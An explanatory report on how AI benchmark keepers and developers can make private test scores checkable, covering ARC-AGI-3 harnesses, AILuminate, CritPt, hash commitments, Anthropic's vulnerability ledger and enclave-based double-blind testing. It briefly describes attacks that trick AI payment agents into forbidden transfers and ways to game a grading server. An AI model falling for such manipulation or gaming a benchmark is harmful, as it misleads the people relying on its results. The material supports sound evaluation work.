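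The best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. OpenAI's own harness retained the model's reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

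| Harness | What the model carries forward | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with compaction | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but these explain little of the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

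OpenAI announced the 99.9% score on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Keeping the games secret did not prevent this confusion. If a developer promised a score of at least 90% on withheld tests, Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other. The Standard harness allows fairer comparisons between companies because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter score may better describe what customers can achieve if they use the same features. A shop whose assistant discards its earlier reasoning could get much worse results than the developer's score suggests.

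### What ARC Prize lets outsiders check

ARC Prize publishes its testing software and labels each score with the harness used. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it also announced the release of 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the 25 public games. For the private games, outsiders see only total scores, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. The replays published with *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* came from the public set, but the scores beside them came from the semi-private set, so readers can't study the games that produced those scores.

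ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter. This is good protection against impossible items like those in SWE-Bench Pro, though readers can't check the results for the private games themselves.

To limit donors' influence, ARC Prize names its donors and promises that they get no access to private games and no say over testing. By contrast, OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has some of its math problems. ARC Prize staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about it. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods but don't check individual results.

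Because ARC Prize publishes these rules, outsiders can notice when its practice differs from them. For example, the policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but both of Astra's runs cost more. ARC Prize may have made an exception or introduced the limit after those runs.

### Practice prompts and hidden prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot resists requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which MLCommons developed with another nonprofit, the AI Verify Foundation. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unsafe financial or medical advice. Each test has one prompt and one response, so the benchmark can't detect problems that develop over a longer conversation.

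MLCommons gives developers practice prompts for finding weaknesses and bases the official grade on hidden ones. The practice prompts are useful only if they resemble the hidden prompts. ARC Prize tries to avoid that similarity because it wants to know how a model handles something new, and training on similar games defeats that purpose. MLCommons, however, achieves part of its aim if training on practice prompts teaches a chatbot to refuse all requests for bomb-making instructions.

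A chatbot may learn only the practice prompts. The keeper of the hidden prompts can check for this by comparing the chatbot's results on both sets. If it does well on the practice prompts and badly on the hidden ones, it has probably learned too narrowly. Tests made from complaints need the same check, to show whether a fix for a complaint about kettles also works for toasters.

A group of specialised language models judges the responses, and people rate a small share to check the models' accuracy. The chatbot then receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. The grades are relative to reference systems. In a hypothetical case, a reference system gives 20 unacceptable responses to 1,000 prompts and a chatbot gives 10, half the reference's failure rate. If the keeper later adopts a safer reference that gives only five, the unchanged chatbot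 will have twice the new reference's failure rate, and its grade could fall.

Relative grades have an advantage when the prompts are secret, because unusually hard prompts or strict judges also lower the reference system's score, which partly corrects the comparison. The same applies to withheld complaints if the developer reports the old model's score beside the new one's. Readers would still need to know which version of the prompts and which reference the keeper used.

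MLCommons opened its working group to anyone, and the paper's contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Their involvement brings expertise and may make companies more willing to accept the results, but it also means that AI developers' employees helped decide which responses count as unacceptable. With so many participants, an organisation like MLCommons has to be strict about who can read the hidden prompts, or some companies will have an advantage.

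### A vendor that ranks its competitors

Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses and originally built its benchmark, IB², to decide when its own systems were ready for release. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) uses the benchmark to rank 11 systems from other companies, several of them competitors. The benchmark has 128 tasks involving invented spreadsheets, documents, charts, tools and databases. Iterate keeps all the tasks private but publishes its procedure, its scoring rules and extensive data about the runs.

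GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 88.34 points, and a system combining two GLM models came last with 41.10. Stenstrom and colleagues warn against reading the table as a precise ranking, because the top two systems are less than a point apart and a different selection of similar tasks could reverse their order. They conclude that the results reliably separate only the last two systems from the other nine and from each other.

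The results also depend heavily on which company hosts the model. Qwen3.6-27B scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 at three hosting companies. The first accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed 13, and the second cut off long responses. Each score comes from a single run, but random variation is unlikely to explain a 42-point difference. A developer's claim to have tested a model is therefore incomplete unless the tests covered the service that customers will use.

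Iterate's counting rule also changes the order. GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth because Iterate counts unusable responses against a system. Luna would have come first, with 90.10, if only usable responses had counted. Stenstrom and colleagues publish both figures, so a reader who disagrees with the rule can see its effect without seeing any task.

Several of Iterate's controls would suit a developer's withheld complaints:

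- Iterate records a hash of every task and answer, and any important change requires a new version number and a recorded review.
- The software that decides whether to repeat a failed request cannot see whether the response was correct, so it can't select wrong answers for another attempt.
- A log accounts for all 17 runs that Iterate started. It published 11, replaced four and stopped two.

The log shows that all four replacement runs scored higher than the runs they replaced, by 5 to 48 points. Iterate says it made the replacements for reasons such as an unstable connection or a host's image limit, without consulting the correct answers. The GLM system got no replacement run. In 23 of its 24 format failures, it had wrapped correctly formatted data in ordinary prose, which Iterate's rules forbid. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a more lenient rule might have raised its score, but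 they refused to rescore it after seeing the results. Readers may disagree with these decisions, which they wouldn't know about without the log.

Other controls were weaker. Iterate set aside about 30% of the tasks to detect when the benchmark had become too easy, then used them for this ranking. Four of the seven task groups are now too easy, by Iterate's own definition, to separate the leading systems, and no unseen tasks remain to confirm that. Iterate's records show only that it had fixed the models' settings by the start of the first run. It also didn't tell any of the companies about the ranking beforehand or give them a chance to reply.

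Iterate leaves its own products out of the table, so it can't rank itself first, but it still has a conflict of interest because it chose the kinds of work to test and developed the tasks against its own systems. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a private set of tests is "unfalsifiable by the reader" and that their controls are not a sufficient answer. They publish seven worked examples, but they wrote these after the runs, and the examples show only how the scoring works. A competitor that suspects a task is faulty can't inspect it. Stenstrom and colleagues suggest next applying their procedure to somebody else's public tests, which would let readers examine both the procedure and the tests.

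### CritPt's grading server

CritPt withholds less than the other benchmarks. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 physics research problems by more than 50 physicists, who kept the answers to 70 of them private. Developers run their own models on the questions and send the responses to a server, which returns the percentage correct.

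The server accepts only complete batches of 70 answers and, by default, ten submissions per account in 24 hours. Requiring complete batches slows down a developer who wants to keep guessing until each answer is right, but doesn't prevent it. The developer can change one answer, resubmit the batch and see whether the score moves by 1.4 points. At ten submissions a day, checking one new answer to every problem would take about a week. Zhu and colleagues also made the answers hard to guess by using long decimals or complicated formulas, so a developer can use the server to confirm a good answer but gets little help finding one.

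A second account would double the number of attempts. For the revised benchmark, CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis now grades submissions only from approved labs and researchers. This makes abuse harder, but it also means fewer people can check a score. The server relies on the submitter to name the model that produced the answers, but an approved researcher can repeat the test once the model is on sale.

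This arrangement would not work for most customer-reported tests, because the question is often the confidential part. Withholding the answer to the kettle question would also do little good, since anyone who read the shop's policy could work out the 14-day limit.

The restrictions on submissions could still be useful. An outside keeper could hold the 40 complaints, run each new model on all of them, report only the total and allow a fixed number of runs per release. The developer's engineers could not then train the model on the specific items it had failed. They need to know about failures to fix them, so the developer could give them the original complaints and let the keeper hold reworded versions for the release test.

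### Generating tests from a secret seed

Some tests keep a random seed secret instead of a permanent store of items. A benchmark on electric power systems publishes the program that generates its items and withholds only the seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes. The same program and seed always produce the same test. Outsiders can check the program for mistakes and generate practice items from other seeds. If the keeper reveals the seed after the test, outsiders can also recreate the exact items and rerun them.

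The keeper should publish a hash of the seed before the test is run, to show that it didn't choose the seed after seeing the results. The seed has to be a long random number, because anyone could discover a short one by trying every possibility until the hash matched. A developer acting as its own keeper could still try thousands of seeds in private and commit to the one that suited its model best. Taking the seed from a public lottery draw, held after the developer had committed to a model, would prevent that.

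Publishing the generator also gives developers unlimited training material, which ARC Prize thinks is how models became so good at its earlier puzzles. Whether this matters depends on the test. For example, practising on a million return policies may teach a model to read them, which is what the shop wants.

Customers report failures one at a time, and no program can generate a failure that nobody has thought of. But once engineers understand a failure, they can often turn it into a template, and a program could then vary the shop, the product, the two conflicting time limits, the purchase date and the misleading story about a relative. After the repair, the developer could publish this program without revealing the original customer, and run it with new seeds to check that the fault hasn't returned. The developer would still need the original complaints to check whether the template left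 out whatever made the model fail.

### Rules for reporting a private score

GUIGuard-Bench, a benchmark for AI systems that operate graphical interfaces, sets rules for reporting results on private items. The keeper freezes the test version, reports private scores separately from public ones and logs removed items.

In the invented example of 300 public tests and 40 withheld complaints, reporting the two sets separately would show the 80% that is hidden in the pooled score, and readers could see the seven deletions in the log. A fixed version would also prevent the developer from changing test items between models without saying so.

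The rules work only if the keeper follows them honestly. A developer could leave a deletion out of its log, and outsiders couldn't tell unless it had published the number of items or a hash of each one beforehand. Even if the log were complete, someone other than the developer would have to read the remaining items to judge whether they were fair.

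## Failures withheld until they are fixed: Anthropic's unpatched vulnerabilities

The kettle item is secret partly because the fault has not been fixed, and software security has long had rules for this kind of secrecy. Publishing a security flaw at once would help attackers, but if the researcher who found it tells only the program's maker, the maker might never fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the maker a set time to fix it, and then publishes.

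Tech Brew reports that the customary period before disclosure is 90 days, and that Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 after Google disclosed a vulnerability under a rigid 90-day rule. The deadline pressures the maker because the maker doesn't control it.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out its rules for reporting them. In November, Anthropic shortened most of the disclosure periods, as described in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

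| Situation | Policy of March 2026 | Flaws reported from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 30 days if high or critical severity, otherwise 45 |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| The maker does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Under the March policy, a software maker that is making progress on a repair can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic may adjust any deadline if the repair is exceptionally complex. The November update allows more time for software that is hard to replace, such as that in critical infrastructure. Anthropic chose the shorter periods because, in its view, a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it can no longer be relied on to stay secret for 90 days.

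### What Anthropic withheld in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected organisations received access through Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. They described very few, because over 99% of everything it had found was still unpatched.

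That figure is weak evidence of how quickly software makers respond, because many of them could not have fixed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to them. Anthropic checks findings before it reports them, and human reviewers had examined only 198 reports at that point.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some claims hard to verify. They therefore published 15 hash commitments, which are codes computed from withheld reports and attack programs. They promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days ("90 plus 45 days") of Anthropic reporting the flaw. In mid-July, Anthropic still listed all 15 codes without the documents. This was within the deadline for any flaw reported since early March. Flaws that Anthropic had not reported had no deadline.

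### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always produces the same code, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the code to the document in any practical amount of time, or find two documents with the same code. A developer could commit to the kettle item as follows:

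1. Write the item, the expected answer and the scoring rule in one file with a fixed format, because even an extra space would change the code.
2. Add a salt, which is a long random number, and compute the hash of the two together.
3. Publish the hash and keep the file and the salt secret.
4. When the reason for secrecy has ended, publish the file and the salt. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the earlier one.

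The salt prevents outsiders from identifying a withheld item by guessing. Suppose the item follows a known template, with 1,000 possible products, 60 possible purchase dates and 30 possible time limits. Without a salt, an ordinary computer could hash all 1.8 million versions in seconds and find the match. An unsalted commitment to a result would be even weaker, since there are only two guesses, "pass" and "fail". With a random 256-bit salt, an outsider would also have to guess the salt. Each item needs its own salt, because publishing one item with a shared salt would expose the rest to guessing.

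The fields Anthropic currently hashes do not include a salt. This is probably safe for its purpose, because the fields include long technical descriptions that nobody could guess word for word. Many customer complaints are much shorter.

One code can also cover a whole list. The simplest method is to put every item's hash in a file and hash the file, but a reader then needs the complete file to check one item. A hash tree avoids this. If H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and c₁ to c₄ are the hashes of four items, the code for the list is:

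root = H( H(c₁ ‖ c₂) ‖ H(c₃ ‖ c₄) )

To prove that the third item was on the list, the developer reveals that item, its salt, c₄ and H(c₁ ‖ c₂). The reader computes c₃, hashes it with c₄, and continues up to the root without seeing the other items. For 40 items the proof needs at most six extra hashes, and for 1,000 it needs ten. The reader can't tell from the root how many items there are, so the developer should publish the number too.

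### From 15 hashes to a public ledger

In May, Anthropic extended the idea to a public ledger of its findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has reported the flaw. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the project's name, the type of flaw and the record behind the hash.

Anthropic (2026) reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. The table compares that day's totals with the May totals, which come from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* and Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*.

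| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to software makers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

About 87% of the possible flaws were still unreported in November, so the countdown to disclosure had not started for them. Many may be duplicates or false alarms. The patch count may be too low, because some makers fix flaws without announcing it.

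Some of the withheld information has been published as planned. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that by May the maker of wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, had patched a flaw that could let attackers forge website certificates, but the technical details were still secret. The November dashboard lists what appears to be the same flaw. These newer records don't open the 15 commitments from April, because Anthropic computes the ledger's hashes with a different version of the hash function and from differently arranged documents.

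In June, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted ten other findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave the makers of the affected software another 30 days. Anthropic had good reason to publish these flaws because they show what its model can do, whereas a developer withholding its own model's failures has less reason to publish them on time.

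Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than when it computed the hash or first listed it. A hash can prove only that a document existed by the time an outsider first saw the hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so its dates did not show when entries had become public.

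### Disputes that the ledger made possible

Garrity found that the September ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and 202 fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings its reviewers had checked were real. These counts are weaker evidence against the claim than they appear, because Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits the record and issues a new hash, and it counts a real flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it. However, outside security firms decide whether a flaw is real, not the software's maintainers. Mythos reported five flaws in Curl, a program for transferring data, and the maintainers confirmed one. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reports that Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, called the excitement about the model mainly marketing.

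The raters also disagree about severity. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard instead compares Claude's ratings with the security firms' and shows exact agreement of 88%, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

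Whether Mythos was necessary is also disputed. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* describes an academic paper in which GPT-5.5 and other public models found some of the same flaws. A flaw is easier to find when you know it exists, so these results don't show that the other models would have found the flaws first, but they suggest that secrecy gives limited protection. Garrity found 18 published cases in which the maker had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

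Hashes settled none of these disputes. Critics needed the published records, the totals and other people's judgements of the same flaws.

### What commitments would prove about a test suite

If the developer in the kettle example published 40 hashes before testing its new model and later revealed the test items behind them, outsiders could confirm that the items existed before the testing and had not been changed since. Those are two of the seven claims behind "the model passed our private tests". A rule like Anthropic's, which keeps hashes on the ledger even when an entry is withdrawn, would also make deletions visible.

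The hashes would not show that the items were sound or representative, or that the model passed them. Carlini and colleagues say that the files behind their own published hashes "could be empty". A developer could also publish hashes of several lists and later reveal the one that suited its model, unless it had to account for every list.

Outsiders can learn more if they choose which items to open. If ten of the 40 are blank or trivial, a person who picks five at random after the hashes are public has a 78% chance of picking at least one of them. The developer could show those five in confidence to an auditor, who would recompute the hashes and read the items.

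If the shop withdraws its permission, the developer may have to delete the complaint, after which nobody can check its hash against the text. The log should record that the item was deleted and when. Otherwise the developer could withhold any inconvenient item by claiming to have deleted it.

### Failures without a clean patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on knowing when a flaw is fixed. A programmer can usually point to the faulty line of code and its replacement, but retraining a model may only reduce how often it gives the wrong return date. If the retrained model answers the kettle question correctly in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. A policy of releasing an item "once fixed" therefore has to state a failure rate and a number of runs.

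The repair may not last either. The next model is trained differently and can fail in the same way, and customers may still use the old version. Publishing the kettle item after one repair could therefore help people cheat shops again a few months later.

Several developers' models may also share a fault. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 models from eight companies by replaying 2,809 attempts to trick an AI payment agent into paying forbidden recipients. When the models saw the attacker's full series of messages, 73 attempts succeeded against at least one model. Forty of those succeeded against more than one, but none against more than five. When the models saw only the attacker's last message, ten attempts succeeded, each against a single model. A developer that finds such a failure and tells nobody may leave other companies' customers exposed, though a failure in one model does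 not prove that every model shares it.

Shayne Longpre and co-authors address this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which makes three proposals for general-purpose AI:

- Researchers would file standard flaw reports, with details such as the system and version, how to reproduce the failure, and how serious and common it seems. They would also follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.
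- A shared centre would pass each report to the other developers and organisations that the flaw might affect.

Much of this already exists for security flaws. Anthropic, for example, refers unanswered reports to an outside coordinator and, when many projects share a flaw, aims to tell everyone affected before publishing it. For behavioural failures like the kettle answer, no shared centre of the proposed kind appears to be in general use.

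Developers also have more control over reports about their own systems. On the reporting platform HackerOne, Anthropic has asked researchers not to disclose a vulnerability in its products until they receive its written confirmation. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and refers them to HackerOne's general guidelines, but the request itself sets no deadline. When Anthropic finds flaws in another company's software, that company cannot block disclosure in this way.

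### Choosing a disclosure threshold

A developer could publish a withheld item, or show it to outsiders, under any of the conditions below, but each condition gives someone an incentive to behave badly.

| Condition | Incentive problem |
|---|---|
| The fault is fixed | The developer decides what counts as fixed, and can keep an embarrassing failure secret by never finishing the repair |
| A deadline passes | The developer can delay registering the complaint, so that the clock starts late |
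| The failure has a certain severity | Whoever assigns the rating controls the timing |
| The customer consents | The developer may not ask, or may offer a discount in return for silence |
| Someone else finds the same failure | The developer has little reason to look for other reports, and may pay finders to stay quiet |

A deadline seems the best default because it is the only condition that eventually takes effect even if nobody acts. It should run from the day the customer complained, which the customer can confirm, rather than the day an engineer accepted the complaint as a test item. Someone other than the developer should approve extensions. If someone else finds the failure before the deadline, the period should be shortened because the failure is already less secret.

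A developer should need a customer's consent to publish the customer's words and details, but not to publish the number of withheld items or the model's score on them. Confidentiality can loosen with time, as it did in Project Glasswing. The project's partners originally asked for confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew, and Anthropic later changed them so that partners could share important findings more widely.

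A severity rule has to state what happens when ratings differ. Under Anthropic's new policy, rating a flaw "high" instead of "medium" shortens the deadline by 15 days. For flaws in other people's software, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. If the developer rated its own model's failures, the same rule would let it choose its own deadline, so the customer or an outside reviewer would need a way to challenge the rating.

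### APort Vault's account of what it withholds

APort Vault, the payment benchmark described above, is a small example of how to report withheld material. It uses 4,371 attacks written by people in a public prize contest to test whether a separate check on each payment stops forbidden transfers. At the levels where the rules allowed payments only to certain recipients, models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it.

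Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and he also designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. He discloses this conflict of interest and publishes the results of all 225,964 completed runs, along with the scoring code. He then lists what is missing:

| Withheld or missing | Reason or effect |
|---|---|
| The contest's software, the judging models' prompts and the signing keys | Releasing a working attack system carries different risks from releasing the attacks |
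| Full transcripts from the model GLM-5.3 | Its developer's terms forbid release; readers will count 424 fewer successful payments than the paper does, but can reproduce the main results |
| Seven contest entries | They contained personal information |
| A promised comparison with human judges | Uchibeke did not complete it in time |

He also separates the claims readers can check with the public data from those they can check only with his company's systems. For example, readers can recount the forbidden transfers, but they can't confirm that the payment check he ran locally behaves like the company's hosted version.

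Uchibeke includes agreement between the judging models among the things readers can check, but elsewhere he says that the figure for it requires private data. Readers can notice this apparent contradiction because he states what each claim depends on. The developer in the kettle example could publish a similar list without revealing any complaint: the number of items withheld (40), the reason for each, the date on which each reason will be reviewed, and the claims that nobody outside the company can yet check.

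## Testing in sealed hardware: Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A hash can show that a withheld test existed before a model was tested, but running the test can still expose it. An outside organisation that holds a test usually has to send it to the developer's servers, where the developer could read it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations announced a trial in which they ran a Gemini model on secret prompts inside hardware designed to hide the prompts from Google and the model from the testers.

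### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the difficulty with sets. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to hide from an evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles swapped. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual when there is an overlap in both directions:

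P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first overlap often includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The second overlap arises because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which Bucknall and colleagues count as information. The owner has no real need to read the tests, but the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals them.

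Evaluators usually rely on contracts. A developer can promise not to record an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator cannot confirm that it kept the promise. Giving the evaluator the weights would solve this, but developers hardly ever do so. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper on the pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues add that these evaluations are voluntary, so a developer can decline one if it dislikes the terms. The evaluator is therefore usually the one that loses privacy.

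### How an enclave proves what it is running

A protected enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software it loads, from the firmware upwards. The chip signs these hashes, and the signed hashes are called the attestation.

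Before sending anything to the enclave, each party makes several checks:

1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, so it comes from a genuine chip.
2. The statement includes a random number that the party has just chosen, so nobody can be replaying an old statement.
3. The hashes match the software that the party agreed to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild that software from its public source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, the hashes identify a fixed program without showing what the program does.
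4. The statement contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The party uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

These checks protect one customer from a cloud company. Two parties who distrust each other can also share an enclave if both approve all its software. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each submit their balance. The program outputs which of them is richer, deletes the balances and shuts down.

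Testing an AI model is harder because the programs are secret too. The developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's code for grading it may contain them as well. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, the list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, because it can't send anything over a network. The evaluator can then approve code that it can't fully read.

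### What happened in the pilot

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its 2.5 family. The first tester was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, says that OpenMined's free PySyft software managed how each side's code was submitted, approved and run.

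The enclave ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip and its host computer in Google's cloud. Google sent in the weights and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts. PySyft is designed to run the code only after both sides have approved it, and to let them choose in advance who receives the results. A diagram in the paper shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave. But in the AVERI run, the model's responses must also have left the enclave, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. OpenMined says Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

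The partners published no score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a little numerical data. The public therefore learned that the procedure was feasible, but learned nothing about the model's safety.

The pilot went well beyond its 2024 predecessor, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried a similar arrangement with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Both the model and the data were public, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes GPT-2 as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

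No outside assessment of the 2026 pilot appears to exist. All 30 of the paper's authors belong to the five participating organisations, and half list Google as their affiliation. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but, according to MINT Research, accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

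### Cost and speed

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article, and report no measurement of their own. Other groups have measured the slowdown on similar chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an H100 enclave added just under 1% to response times for a fairly large model with long inputs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5–7% for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting.

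The slowdown is greater when evaluators look inside the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report slowdowns of 33–38% in tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with a tool that copies a model's internal activity as it answers. Normally, the main processor can start a long recorded sequence of operations on the graphics chip with one instruction. The tool has to run its own code between those operations, so the processor must send hundreds of instructions for each token, each over an encrypted link. With the recorded sequences switched off, a model ran 33% slower inside the enclave than outside it, even without the tool.

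Enclaves without graphics chips are much slower and more expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At those rates, running 40 customer complaints 20 times each, with replies of 200 tokens, would take about a day and cost $9. The graphics chip would take 13 minutes, and a 5% slowdown would add about 40 seconds.

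For a test suite of that size, even the slow version is practical. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, though they do not say how much time or money this took. The pilot's model fitted on one chip. A larger model would need many, and the paper leaves encrypted connections between large numbers of chips for future work.

### How much the testers had to trust Google

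The announcement, by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper admits three weaknesses in the proof:

- Some of the code for running Gemini used Google's private functions. Replacing them all would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict everything that ran alongside its prompts. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
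- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it and confirm the hash.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

These weaknesses matter more because Google ran the cloud, owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't read, and helped verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, but this is less reassuring when the cloud company has an interest in the test. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have been much harder than reading the records of an ordinary online service. But AVERI still had to trust the company it was hiding the prompts from. Running the same test in another company's cloud,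 with an independent service to verify the attestation, would remove part of this problem.

### What attestation leaves open

Once the weaknesses above are fixed, attestation can prove that a particular program ran. If the program also hashes its inputs and result, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the proof covers the model, the test data and the score. This is strong evidence that the developer did not swap models or edit the result, but several other questions remain.

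Sealed hardware can't show whether the tests are any good. An enclave would sign a score of 100% on 40 blank prompts just as it would on 40 real complaints. It also can't verify grading done elsewhere. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's responses after the enclave had released them, so a published score would still have depended on AVERI's judgement. Schnabl and colleagues put the grading program inside the enclave, which makes the calculation provable but doesn't show whether the grader was right to reject "two weeks" when the expected answer was "14 days".

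The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the public service in an enclave too. Before answering a customer, the enclave compares the hash of its model with the hash in the published audit and stops if they differ. Each answer includes a proof that the audited model produced it.

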